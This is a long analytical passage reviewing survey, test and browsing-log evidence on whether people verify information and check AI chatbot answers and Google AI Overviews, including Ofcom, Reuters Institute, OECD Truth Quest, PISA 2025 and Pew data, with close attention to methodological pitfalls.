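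Responses to the scam email are the best evidence of a decline in the series. The share of people who responded safely fell from 2022 to 2023 and again from 2023 to 2024, while the survey method stayed the same. Ofcom's *Adults’ Media Literacy Research 2024 Technical Report* puts the margin of error for a figure like this at under two points, so a drop from 88% to 83% is unlikely to be chance.

It is harder to say what declined, because the test contains a scam email but no genuine one. A lower score could mean that people became less suspicious of all email rather than worse at telling scams from real messages. People in online panels also sometimes rush, and a careless answer counts as unsafe. In 2024, 92% of over-65s responded safely to the email, against 70% of those aged 25 to 34, but younger adults were better at identifying a fake social media profile. Neither task is much like judging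 a chatbot's answer about diet.

Between 2023 and 2024, Britons reported thinking harder about whether information was true, but did slightly worse on the scam email and on both search questions. A general rise in suspicion wouldn't explain this, because it should have helped people catch more scams. They may have become warier of news but not of emails about parcel deliveries, or they may have learned what answer a careful person would give.

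People's confidence doesn't show that they can check what they see. In 2024, about four in ten search users were confident that they could recognise advertising but failed the search test. In an earlier survey, reported in Shiny Shiny's *1 in 3 can’t spot ‘fake news’, claims Ofcom research* (2022), 69% of adults were confident about identifying misinformation, but only 22% could pick out the signs that a genuine post was genuine without making a mistake. Among 12- to 17-year-olds, the figures were 74% and 11%. Requiring a perfect answer makes the gap look wider than a simple real-or-fake question would.

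### What the 2025 redesign does to the trend

Ofcom has changed its method twice since the 2019 survey. In 2021 it added online-only surveys to its interviews at home. By 2024 it was running three surveys, and the questions on truth, scams and search results were in one conducted only with an online panel. The Ofcom technical report says that the online surveys used the same approach from 2021 to 2024, so their results are comparable wherever the question stayed the same.

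For 2025, Ofcom returned to a single survey so that it could analyse people's answers across different subjects (*Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles*, 2026). It surveyed 7,533 adults from late September to late November 2025, some through online panels and some face to face. Ofcom describes trends as "indicative due to changes in methodology".

Adding a different kind of respondent can produce a trend even if nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose that 83% of online panel members respond safely to the scam email, and 78% (an invented figure) of people interviewed face to face do. If a fifth of the new sample is interviewed face to face, the overall result is 82%, which matches the published fall from 83% to 82%.

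With 7,533 people, chance could shift a result by little more than a percentage point either way, but a difference between survey methods stays the same size however many people take part. Running the old and new surveys side by side for a year would show how large that difference is. The regulator made a similar check under its previous design by putting the same key questions in all three surveys, and found that it didn't need to adjust the results.

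Some headline measures fell sharply in 2025. The share of social media users who actively post, share or comment fell from 61% to 49% in a year, and the share of online adults who thought the benefits of being online outweighed the risks fell from 72% to 59%. Falls this large are possible in one year, but they should raise some doubt when they coincide with a new survey. Ofcom says that online panels contain too few infrequent internet users. It corrects for this by weighting, but a change in the mix of respondents could still lower any measure of online activity.

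The share of UK adults using AI tools went from 23% in 2023 to 31% in 2024 and 54% in 2025. An effect on checking would have been easiest to see during the second, larger jump, but the survey's method changed at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether checking declined. The change also makes the size of the jump uncertain. Ofcom says that the 2025–26 results of its separate survey of news habits aren't directly comparable with earlier years either.

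These surveys therefore can't reliably show whether Britons checked less or more in 2025 than in 2024. A second wave using the new method would start a usable series, but its baseline would date from a time when more than half of adults already used AI.

### 4% or 42%?

The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at the University of Oxford, runs a large annual survey called the Digital News Report. In 2026 it asked people in 27 countries and territories how often they click through to the original news source. Only 4% said they always or often do so from AI chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media (*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, Reuters Institute, 2026).

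These percentages are shares of everyone surveyed, and only 9% of respondents in those places use a chatbot for news. Among those users, 42% click regularly, according to a summary by NUNS, a Serbian journalists' association, *2026 Digital News Report* (2026). The summary describes the group as people whose primary news source is a chatbot. That can't be right, because such people are only about 1% of respondents, and 42% of 1% is far less than the 4% of all respondents who click regularly. The figure does fit all chatbot news users, because 4% divided by 9% is about 44%, and rounding can explain the difference.

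The two bases are easy to mix up. The Decoder compares the 44% of active users who trust AI-generated news with the 4% who click through, as if both figures described the same people. The 4% figure given earlier for people who get news from chatbots contains the same mistake. The share of those people who don't click through regularly is closer to 58% than 96%.

The gap between chatbots and search engines also mostly reflects how many people use each for news, as Amy Ross Arguedas, a co-author of the survey, explains in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026). Chatbot users might even click more often than search users. If more than about 45% of respondents use search engines for news, then 19% of the whole sample is less than 42% of search users.

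Comparisons between countries need the same care. In South Korea, 8% of all respondents regularly click through from chatbots and 14% use chatbots for news, so a little over half of those users regularly click through. In the UK the figures are 1% and 4%, which suggests a quarter, but with numbers this small the share could be anywhere from about 11% to 43% because of rounding alone.

The share of the whole population who click is more useful to a publisher worried about lost visitors, but the share of users who click is a better measure of people's habit of checking. The two can move in opposite directions. If chatbot news use grew from 9% to 20% of the population while the share of users who click fell from 42% to 30%, the share of the whole population who click would rise from about 4% to 6%, even though users had become less likely to look at a source.

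The 42% figure is also not a good guess for the public at large, because current users are unusually keen on news. Among the most intensive news consumers, 18% use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. As less interested people start using chatbots, the share who click may fall even if no existing users change their habits. More surveys are needed to find out, because the Institute first tried to measure clicking from chatbots in this way in 2026.

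### Why people click

Opening a source counts as checking only if the reader uses it to test the answer. When the Reuters Institute asked people why they click through, the most common reason was wanting more detail. Chatbot users gave this reason less often (51%) than search users (59%) or social media users (60%), and were more likely than either group to say they wanted to verify the news or find out more about the source. This is mildly encouraging, though it describes only people who click through.

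A third of chatbot news users (33%) said they ask the chatbot to assess how reliable a news source is. This use ranks highly in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is poor, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. The survey answer doesn't show whether users are verifying claims independently, because that depends on who made the claim. Someone who reads a newspaper story and asks a chatbot about the paper's record is getting a second view from outside the paper. If the claim came from the chatbot, which cited the paper, a user who asks the same chatbot whether the paper is reliable is still relying on the system that made the claim.

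AI answers in search results raise a similar problem. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries. Among those who had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week, 33% said they always or often click its links, 37% sometimes, and 28% rarely or never. Of those who trusted AI answers, 46% said they click regularly, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them, which suggests that clicking is not mainly a response to doubt.

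The report offers two explanations. People who trust an answer may follow its links to read more about a subject that already interests them. Or clicking may build trust, because people find that the source matches the answer and then trust the next answer more. In the second case, people are checking when they click, and their trust is justified.

A third possibility is that people who distrust AI answers scroll straight past them to the ordinary results. They would rarely click links inside the answers, so survey questions about those links would make them look like poor checkers, even though they go directly to evidence that doesn't come from the AI. In the survey's written comments, some respondents said they treat the AI answer as a first pass and then look elsewhere, particularly on health or politics, and a click count would miss this checking too.

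A change in how often people click therefore wouldn't prove a change in how much they doubt or verify. The same caution applies to comparing age groups. Nearly 40% of 18- to 24-year-olds said they click through often, against 28% of people aged 55 and over. But in Britain, the youngest adults were the worst at recognising paid search results, with 37% answering correctly in 2024 against 59% of over-65s. Young adults may visit more sources than older people but be less able to tell why a search engine showed those sources.

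### More AI answers, and more trust among users

The Institute's surveys provide much better evidence that people are seeing more AI answers. Across the six countries, the share who had used AI to get information in the past week rose from 11% in 2024 to 24% in 2025 and 38% in 2026. The samples come from panels that people choose to join, and the Institute doesn't treat differences of two points or less as meaningful, but these yearly increases of 13 and 14 points are far larger.

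Most people who use AI for information trust it. In the 2026 survey, Simon reports, 75% of people who asked AI factual questions trusted the answers, as did 76% of those who wanted advice and 72% of those who got news from it. In 2025, 50% of people who had seen AI search answers trusted them. The results for the two years aren't directly comparable, because the 2026 group chose to ask an AI, while many in the 2025 group found an AI answer at the top of their search results.

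This choice makes a large difference in the Digital News Report, where 44% of chatbot news users trusted news from chatbots in 2026, compared with 17% of non-users. People who trust a tool are more likely to start using it, and using it without noticing problems may raise their trust further. One survey can't separate these two effects, or show whether the trust is misplaced, since that depends on how often the answers are right. Simon adds that people who get information from AI say they now use search engines less. Some may be losing a convenient way to find independent evidence, although an ordinary search now often begins with an AI answer too.

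The trend is similar in the US. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from August 2026 in which 59% of US adults said they see such summaries often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025. Eddy notes that the summaries may have become more common, or people may be noticing them more. The share who weren't sure how often they see them fell from 13% to 9%, which suggests that noticing played some part.

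In the same survey, 15% of US adults said they get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). Of those who ever do, 57% said they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. That figure counts only the errors people noticed, and may include correct statements they disbelieved, so it doesn't show how well people catch errors. If it rises next year, chatbots may have become less accurate, or users may have become better at spotting mistakes or simply more suspicious. A fall could mean that the answers have improved or that people are missing more of the errors.

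### How far people can report their own checking

Few people will remember how many links they opened last week, so they estimate, and the usual answer options, such as "often", are open to interpretation. Someone who opens three sources a week might say they check "often" whether they see ten AI answers a week or sixty, although the share they check would fall from 30% to 5%. With exposure growing as fast as the Pew and Reuters figures suggest, surveys could miss a real decline. Browsing logs avoid this problem because they record the clicks.

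People also like to appear careful, as the Institute warns in both of its surveys. Suppose that 20% of people regularly check AI answers, and that 30% of the rest say they do. The survey result is 44%. If real checking then halves to 10%, and 30% of the rest still say they check, the result is 37%. The survey shows the right direction, but a fall of seven points instead of ten. The usual defence of self-report is that the trend can be right even if the level is wrong.

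This defence fails if people exaggerate more over time. Warnings about AI errors are now common, and they remind people that a sensible person checks. If 40% of the non-checkers claim to check in the later year, the survey result is 46%, a rise of two points even though real checking has halved. The rise in reported vigilance in Britain between 2023 and 2024 could be partly due to this effect, but the survey cannot show how much.

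Even if people remembered and reported their habits accurately, their answers would be hard to compare across years because the meaning of "checking" has changed. In 2009 it could mean looking for a padlock before entering a card number. By 2019 the recognised checks included comparing websites and looking for an author's name. In 2024, half of the people who said they question information online read the comments to help them decide, and the same share looked at other sites or apps. In the 2025 survey, according to Price, about 41% judged credibility by comments and reactions. Comments come from outside the original source and sometimes include a correction, but they can also be many people repeating the same mistake.

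The newest way to check a claim is to ask a chatbot. Someone who compared two websites in 2019 and now asks a chatbot whether its own answer is true could honestly say in both years that they check what they read.

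## Tests of how well people judge claims

Tests avoid relying on people's descriptions of their own habits. The tester shows people claims, knowing which are false, and counts how many they judge correctly. This mainly measures skill, because people who take a test have already agreed to pay attention. Showing a decline requires giving a comparable test to a similar group some years later. Researchers have mostly run the tests closest to judging everyday claims only once or on groups that don't match, while the tests with long records measure broader reading or computer skills.

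### Truth Quest

In January and February 2024, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, ran an online test called Truth Quest. *The OECD Truth Quest Survey* (Lesher, Pawelec and Fogarassy, 2024) reports the results for 40,765 people in 21 countries. A polling company recruited about 2,000 people in each country from online panels, matching them to the population by age, gender, region, education and income.

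The OECD started with more than 25,000 claims about health, the environment and international affairs that fact-checkers had judged. It removed claims about famous or heated subjects, such as COVID-19, and about the countries taking part, and eventually kept 54. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote 12 more, half of them true. Each respondent saw 28 claims laid out as social media posts and marked each one true or false. The score is the share they got right, so guessing would give about 50%.

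The average score was 60%, with Finland highest at 66% and Brazil lowest at 54%. People recognised 71% of satire, 64% of disinformation and 54% of misinformation as false. The OECD defines disinformation as falsehood that someone spreads on purpose to deceive, whereas people spread misinformation without meaning harm. People accepted 56% of true claims as true.

The country ranking partly reflects how suspicious people are, not only how well they judge claims, because most of the claims were false. The OECD balanced the test across six types of claim, five of which are false or misleading. Even with the GPT-4 claims included, half of which were true, someone who called every post false would probably have scored around 70%, above Finland's average. Finns recognised only 56% of true claims, ten points below their overall score, while Americans did best of all on true claims, at 63%. Suspicion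 also accounts for part of the difference between age groups. People over 65 were ten points better than the youngest adults at recognising satire as false, but five points worse at recognising true claims as true.

Across all countries, people called 61% of false claims false and 44% of true claims false. This gives a d′ (the measure of discernment) of roughly 0.43, which is low. But the task had no step for looking anything up, though people could expand a post to read more of it. The low score shows that people are poor at judging unfamiliar posts by their appearance. A careful person might answer "I'd have to check", but the test didn't offer that option.

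Confidence was almost useless as a guide to skill. People who felt confident about recognising false content scored 61%, and those who didn't scored 60%. Lesher and colleagues conclude that this calls into question the use of perception surveys on the subject. They worded the confidence question to form a time series with a 2018 European survey, but the question is the part of Truth Quest that is least informative about skill.

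### AI-written claims were easier to judge

Respondents were better at judging claims written by GPT-4 than claims written by people. The table compares disinformation and true claims from each source. The d′ figures are rough because they come from averages across all respondents, not from each person's answers.

| Who wrote the claims | Disinformation called false | True claims called false | d′ |
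|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 44% | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 37% | 0.98 |

People did better on both the true and the false claims, so they could tell these claims apart more easily, and extra suspicion of AI text can't explain the gap.

The OECD's test doesn't show that AI falsehoods are easier to catch in general. The human-written falsehoods had circulated widely enough for a fact-checker to review them, which to some extent selected for plausible ones. The OECD also tried out 170 human-written claims on a separate group before choosing 54, but used GPT-4's 12 almost unchanged. Finally, GPT-4 was writing falsehoods on request, whereas a chatbot that gives a patient the wrong diet advice makes an error within an otherwise sensible answer, and spotting that error is a different task.

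The survey also included a small experiment on labels. The last claim each person saw was true and written by a human, but was labelled as AI-generated. Among people who expected AI to improve their lives, 59% called the claim true, compared with 52% of those who didn't. The two groups had the same overall scores, so the difference comes from how they reacted to the label. If public opinion of AI soured over a few years, people would presumably reject more claims labelled as AI-generated, including true ones, and a test containing only false claims would show this as an improvement.

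The OECD has turned part of the survey into a public statistic, *Ability of adults to identify online disinformation created by generative AI*. It is based on only six false claims, and each respondent saw between three and six of them. The 2024 results, which the OECD's *Dis/misinformation hub* also uses, cover a single point in time, after chatbots had become common. A second wave would still be worthwhile. With 2,000 people per country, the margin of error on one question is about two percentage points, so a change of three points or more between waves would usually be detectable. The second wave would have to repeat some of the old claims as anchor items and keep the same mix of true and false claims.

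### Twenty headlines

The Misinformation Susceptibility Test, or MIST (Maertens, Götz and colleagues, *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test*, 2023), has a fairer balance of questions. It asks people to sort 20 headlines, ten real and ten fake, so someone who calls everything fake scores 50%, no better than guessing. It also gives separate scores for recognising real news, recognising fake news, and a general tendency to believe or disbelieve. An early language model, GPT-2, wrote the candidate fake headlines, so the MIST literally tests how well people judge what AI says, though GPT-2's output was crude by today's standards.

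Maertens and colleagues published norms for adults in the US and the UK, so that later testers can compare a new group with them. In 2023 the polling company YouGov gave the test to about 1,500 Americans, who got roughly two thirds of the headlines right. Younger adults did worse than older ones.

Those results could serve as a baseline, but the headlines go out of date. A real headline about public attitudes to the European Union was easy to recognize when it was news. A few years later, readers have to guess whether it ever appeared, so a lower score might mean only that the headline is old. New headlines would avoid this problem but might be easier or harder than the originals. The MIST also shows people only a headline, with no source to open and no time to look it up. Like Truth Quest, it measures people's first impression of a claim, which might lead them to check it.

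### Spotting what a machine made

Tests of whether people can recognise AI-made images, voices and text give even lower scores. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues pooled 56 papers in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (2024) and found an average accuracy of about 56%, with a margin of error that included 50%. Accuracy for text was about 52%. These scores will probably fall as the fakes improve, even if people's eyesight and judgement don't get worse.

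A person who fails a deepfake test can still be good at verification. If a photograph appears to show a flooded hospital, they may not be able to tell from the image whether it is real, but they can call the hospital, check the local newspaper, or look for pictures taken by other people nearby. Falling scores on deepfake tests would mean that pictures and recordings had become weaker evidence by themselves, and that people needed outside evidence more often. Measuring whether people can find and use that evidence requires a different kind of test.

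### Tests with the web open

For *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford University watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. One task was to compare the sites of two American paediatric organisations: the main professional body, which has tens of thousands of members, and a small group that broke away over adoption by same-sex couples. The small group's site looks respectable and cites research.

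Historians and students tended to stay on the page, reading closely and looking at the layout, the references and the web address. The fact-checkers hardly read the page, but opened new tabs, searched for the organisation's name and learned within a minute or two who was behind it. Wineburg and McGrew called this lateral reading, and their group later turned it into lessons for schools.

The finding conflicts with the idea that checking a page means reading it carefully. The people who read the page most closely gave its authors the most chances to persuade them. The finding also means that a test without web access can't measure the skill, however good its questions are.

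In a much larger study, *Students' Civic Online Reasoning* (2021), Breakstone, Smith and colleagues tested 3,446 US high school students who had web access in 2018 and 2019. In one task, students watched an anonymous video on social media that claimed to show election fraud in the United States. The footage came from Russia, and a short search would have turned up articles saying so. Just over half of the students called the video strong evidence of fraud. In another task, students judged a website about climate change, and 96% didn't consider how its ties to the fossil fuel industry might affect its credibility.

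This evidence dates from four years before ChatGPT came out, and it shows that teenagers who could search freely mostly didn't, or didn't search for the right thing. So if a test in 2026 finds that students rarely look beyond the page, that doesn't mean they used to.

The study's sample resembled US high school students in general, so it could serve as a baseline if someone repeated the study. The Stanford group had given students some similar tasks in 2015 and 2016, but at other schools and partly to other age groups, so the two sets of results can't be read as a trend. A repeat would also need some new tasks, because Stanford's tests of lateral reading mostly have students find out who is behind a website, and a chatbot's answer has no author in that sense. The reader has to look up the claim itself, or find which cited page it came from and then check who wrote that page.

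### PISA and the long fall in reading

Since 2000, PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, has repeatedly tested carefully drawn samples on a common scale, which the other tests haven't done. The latest round, in 2025, tested more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies. The reading test bears directly on verification because, according to the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025*, it covers locating information, understanding texts, and evaluating and reflecting on them. The reading framework didn't change for 2025.

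Reading scores across OECD countries peaked around 2012 and are now the lowest PISA has recorded. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports a fall of 28 points between 2015 and 2025, compared with the 20 or so points that 15-year-olds typically gain in a year of school. The OECD's *Foreword* to the results puts the fall since 2018 at 25 points, and its *Student performance in PISA 2025* puts the fall since 2022 at 14. Scores therefore fell by roughly 3 points from 2015 to 2018, 11 from 2018 to 2022 and 14 from 2022 to 2025.

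| Period | Change in reading score | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2018 | −3 | −1.0 |
| 2018 to 2022 | −11 | −2.8 |
| 2022 to 2025 | −14 | −4.7 |

Nearly all students in the 2022 round took the test before ChatGPT's release that November. So the decline began several years before chatbots could have had any effect, and about half of the ten-year fall had already happened by then.

The other half of the decline in reading scores came afterwards, and faster, which a pessimist could fairly point to. However, science scores fell by only a statistically insignificant three points between 2022 and 2025, and it isn't obvious why chatbots would harm reading but not science. The students tested in 2025 were also about ten or eleven when the pandemic hit, an age when children usually move from basic literacy to harder comprehension. The OECD's analysis lists other possible causes, including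 noisier classrooms, more absence from school, less reading for pleasure and more time on social media, and doesn't single out any of them. Over the same three years, reading scores rose by about 15 points in Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, where teenagers also have phones and chatbots.

Losses were steepest among better-off students, whose reading scores fell 20 points from 2022 to 2025, compared with four points for disadvantaged students. If better-off students also took up AI sooner, that would fit the theory that AI caused the losses, but also several other theories.

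### Did judging sources get worse?

A lower reading score doesn't by itself mean that students judge sources less well. In the *Foreword*, the OECD's education director, Andreas Schleicher, describes the decline in evaluating information and connecting multiple sources as the most troubling part of the results. The detailed chapter reports that between 2018 and 2022, success rates did fall most on harder tasks such as evaluating and reflecting, and least on finding a single piece of information. But over the whole period from 2018 to 2025, the fall was more even across task types, though it was largest on tasks that used long texts.

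Students therefore got worse at evaluating sources, but by 2025 the decline was not specific to that skill. They were struggling more with nearly everything they had to read, especially when there was a lot of it. This broader decline may matter as much for checking AI answers as a specific loss of judgement would. If a chatbot cites a 30-page guideline, someone who can't get through it can't compare it with the answer, even if they know how to judge sources.

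PISA tests how fluently students read partly by asking them to mark very simple sentences, which most 15-year-olds can understand, as sensible or not. The share of "hasty readers", who answered quickly and wrongly, rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025 according to the chapter, or to 9% according to the summary of the same results.

The evidence is mixed on whether reading scores fell because students tried less. The test doesn't count towards anyone's grades, and students reported putting less effort into it than earlier groups had. OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles (2018-2025)* looks for signs of this in how students behaved. But students were slightly less likely than before to tick the same box all the way down a questionnaire, a common sign of inattention. Tiredness is a poor explanation for the fall, because scores more often than not dropped most among students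 who took the reading test in the first hour. If students were tiring sooner, scores should have dropped most among those who took it in the second hour.

Low effort makes a test of ability less accurate, but it is part of what a test of verification should measure, because nobody makes people try when they read an AI answer at home. A student who can evaluate a source but rushes may catch no more errors than one who can't.

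### Judging scientific information

The 2025 PISA science test measured source evaluation more directly. One of its three subscales covers finding scientific information, judging its credibility and flaws, and using it to make decisions. At Level 2, which PISA treats as the minimum for taking part in society, students can judge a source's credibility using one criterion, such as the author's expertise. Students at Levels 3 and 4 can compare sources and assess whether the evidence supports a claim. Across OECD countries, 74% of students reached Level 2 or above on the science test as a whole, and 7% reached the top two levels.

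A quarter of 15-year-olds can't reliably apply even one test of credibility to a scientific source. This subscale was new in 2025, so we don't know whether the share used to be smaller. The overall science score fell by about seven points over the decade, much less than the reading score did, and the proportion of students below Level 2 grew by three percentage points.

Based on a questionnaire, the same report also concludes that over half of students may be vulnerable to misinformation, which sounds much more alarming. Only 46% of students said they both check the credibility of sources and trust scientific evidence over common sense. But another 37% said they check sources and rely on common sense. So 83% of students say they check sources, and the "over half" figure depends mostly on their answers about common sense. The questionnaire also relies on self-report, so students may not check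 sources as much as they say.

PISA 2025 also asked students about AI, and 46% said they use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. Students who use AI for particular school tasks, such as summarising texts or doing research, scored about 20 points lower in science than those who don't use it. Students who use AI weekly for general purposes scored about the same as non-users. Students who find science hard have more reason to ask for a summary, so the gap could exist even if AI did them no harm.

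In the round's new test, Learning in the Digital World, students worked through programming and computer-modelling problems with the help of tutorials and feedback. About two thirds of those in OECD countries reached the level at which they begin to make rapid progress. As the Scottish Government points out, the test did not measure whether students could search for information online or judge how reliable a source is, so the results don't show how well they check claims. There are also no earlier results for comparison.

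### Adults, and 13-year-olds at a computer

PISA tests only one age group, so it can't show whether adults are losing skills, but the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills can. It tests people aged 16 to 65 in their homes. The first cycle began in 2011, and the second, published in December 2024, covered about 160,000 adults in 31 countries and economies. Literacy, which in this survey includes evaluating written texts, improved significantly only in Finland and Denmark. It stayed about the same or fell everywhere else with comparable results. Average literacy in the US dropped by about 12 points between 2017 and 2023.

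Most of the second cycle's interviews took place between late 2022 and mid-2023, when ChatGPT was only a few months old. That is too short a time for chatbots to have caused more than a very small part of the decline in adult literacy. Some of the decline may also reflect changes in the population rather than in individuals' abilities, because countries aged and took in more people who were tested in a second language.

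The survey's other relevant measure, in the first cycle, had adults solve problems using simulated websites and email, which is fairly close to looking something up. The second cycle replaced this with "adaptive problem solving", in which the situation changes as people work on it, and the two scores aren't comparable. If the OECD had kept the old tasks, we could now see how adults' online problem-solving changed in the decade before chatbots.

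ICILS, an international study, tests the computer and information literacy of students in their eighth year of school. Working in a simulated computer environment, students find information, judge how useful and reliable it is, and use it to make something. The study ran in 2013, 2018 and 2023. In the latest round, 43% of students scored below the second of four levels. Many of them could follow explicit instructions on a computer but needed help to gather and manage information. Germany's average fell from 523 to 518 to 502 over the three rounds, and several other countries also scored lower in 2023 than in 2018.

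As with adult literacy, the testing came too soon after ChatGPT's release for chatbots to be a likely cause. Between 2018 and 2023, young people's use of devices grew while their scores fell, which undermines the assumption that children will pick up information skills just by growing up using screens.

All three series point to declines that began before chatbots were in common use. AI answers may demand more of readers than search results did, and in many countries people were already reading less well when those answers arrived than they had a decade earlier. Only PISA has a result from after chatbots became common, and it can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of everything else that changed.

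### A test that includes AI, in 2029

The next PISA round, in 2029, will include a test of "media and artificial intelligence literacy". *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of what the test will cover. The paper's expert group includes Renee Hobbs, a specialist in media literacy, and Jon Roozenbeek, who worked on the MIST.

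The draft lists five competences: reflecting and acting ethically and responsibly, accessing and using media, analysing and evaluating media, participating and collaborating, and creating media. Analysing and evaluating is the closest to verification. The group treats AI as part of the media that students have to understand. Students should know, for instance, that a system's data and design choices affect its answers, and that AI also selects what people see.

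Students will work in a simulated computer environment with tools such as a chat window and a web browser. In the sample task, a chat message explains the assignment. The student opens a website with a news item to analyse, then searches for keywords in a new tab. They can open several of the results in separate tabs before responding. This is roughly lateral reading as the Stanford group described it, in a form that could be given in dozens of countries at once.

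An international test that lets students search in a simulated browser would fill the largest gap in the existing tests. Truth Quest has international samples but doesn't include searching, while the Stanford study includes searching but tested only American students. A simulated browser can also record whether students left the original page, which separates those who never looked elsewhere from those who looked and judged badly. But students in an exam know that something is probably wrong with the news item, and they can search only pages that the test's designers wrote. Any imitation chatbot in the test will also be out of date by the time the results appear.

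The 2029 round of PISA will provide a baseline but no trend. The students who take it will have been about nine years old when ChatGPT came out, so it can't show what teenagers could do before then. A second measurement isn't certain, because the extra subject in PISA usually changes from one round to the next. That is why Learning in the Digital World has no successor planned for 2029. Unless the OECD keeps the 2029 subject or moves some of its tasks into the regular reading test, the first international test of how students check claims in a world with AI will also be given only once.

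## Search and browsing records: do people look past the AI answer?

Browsing records show what people do when nobody is testing them or asking about their habits. They show whether someone who saw an AI answer then opened anything else, but not whether that person judged a claim correctly. The best records cover Google's AI Overviews.

### What 900 Americans clicked

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers 900 US adults who let an app log the pages they visited in March 2025. They belonged to a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits by sampling home addresses, so the panel should resemble the general population more closely than one people sign up for themselves. The participants made 68,879 distinct Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI Overview.

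| What the user did next | Overview on the page | No Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the Overview | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

On the remaining two thirds or so of visits, people went to another Google page or to a site that wasn't among the results. So in most searches, people didn't click a result even when there was no AI answer.

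The gap in click rates between 8% and 15% could come from the kinds of searches people made rather than from the overviews. Overviews appeared on 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types a shop's name wants to go to its website, while someone who asks when the clocks change wants a date and might not have clicked a link even without an overview.

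Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, tried to allow for this with a mixed-effects logistic regression. Their model predicts the odds of a click from whether an Overview was present and from the form of the search: its length, whether it was a question, and whether it had both a noun and a verb. It also gives each person their own starting point, because some people click far more than others. In simplified form:

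log-odds of a click = the person's own baseline + effect of the Overview + effect of the search's form

The coefficient for an Overview was −0.68, which means the odds of a click roughly halve (e^−0.68 ≈ 0.51). For a person with a 15% chance of clicking, the odds fall from 0.18 (0.15 ÷ 0.85) to 0.09, a chance of about 8%.

The full model also lets the Overview's effect vary with the form of the search. For a ten-word question with a noun and a verb, the published coefficients add up to about −0.24, which would lower the odds of a click by only a fifth. Some of those coefficients are imprecise, but Overviews appear most often on long questions, where the difference in clicking may be much smaller than a half.

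Clicking also varied more from person to person than from page to page. Someone one standard deviation above the average had about five times the average person's odds of clicking, so the national figure combines people who routinely open results with people who hardly ever do.

Pew could not see the result pages its panellists saw in March, so it repeated the searches in April and recorded what came up. Some Overviews would have appeared or vanished in between, so some of Pew's labels would have been wrong. Such errors usually make two groups look more alike than they are. For example, if people clicked a result on 6% of pages with an Overview and 15.5% of pages without one, and a fifth of the pages labelled as having an Overview had none in March, the measured rate for pages with an Overview would be about 8%.

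Another error could work in the opposite direction, by undercounting clicks. Pew counted a click only if the next page a person visited matched a link on the April version of the results. If the links had changed, Pew counted the click as leaving for an unrelated site. The 1% figure for cited sources is especially vulnerable to undercounting because Pew collected only the first three sources in each Overview. In Search Engine Journal's *Validity Of Pew Research On Google AI Search Results Challenged*, Roger Montti asked Google the same question in two browsers and got different sets of cited links.

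In a statement quoted by PPC Land, Google rejected the study for "flawed methodology" and a "skewed queryset", and said it had seen no significant drop in total traffic to websites. Its head of search also described total clicks as relatively stable from year to year in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025). This could be true alongside Pew's results, since total clicks stay the same if people search 20% more but click a sixth less often per search. Clicks per search matter more than total clicks for judging whether people check AI answers.

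Montti's article also reports a weak objection, that Pew's searches are a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions Google handles each month. A sample's precision depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the population. The number of people is a more serious limit, since only 647 panellists used Google that month and the margin of error for adults under 30 was almost 14 percentage points. The study is good enough to compare pages with and without Overviews, but not to compare younger and older adults.

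### An experiment that hid the Overviews

Chapekis and colleagues say their data can't show whether Overviews caused the difference. Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested for a causal effect with an experiment, described in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. In January 2026, they recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and had them install a Chrome extension on their computers. The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups for two weeks. In the control group (396 people), Google worked as usual. In the second group (374), the extension removed every Overview and moved the remaining results up to fill the space. It sent the third group (295) to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search.

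Because chance decided who saw Overviews, the first two groups should have had similar habits and similar questions. The extension also worked out which searches would have shown an Overview had it not removed them, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kinds of search in both groups. These are the results from their April draft:

| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an Overview** | | |
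| Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| **Searches that did not** | | |
| Clicks to outside sites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches with no such click | 50% | 47% |

An updated analysis in *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) estimates that an Overview reduces clicks by 39.8% and increases searches without a click by 34.5%, both in relative terms. In the draft, the share of searches without a click rose by 18 percentage points.

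The lower half of the table tests the design, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. The two groups behaved almost identically there, and they made about the same number of searches. More than 95% of participants either noticed no change to Google or weren't sure, so knowing what the study was about probably doesn't explain the extra clicks. The study had fewer participants than the 1,500 in Agarwal and Sen's registered plan, but their pilot work suggested that 125 per group would be enough to detect a change of five points, so the shortfall hardly matters.

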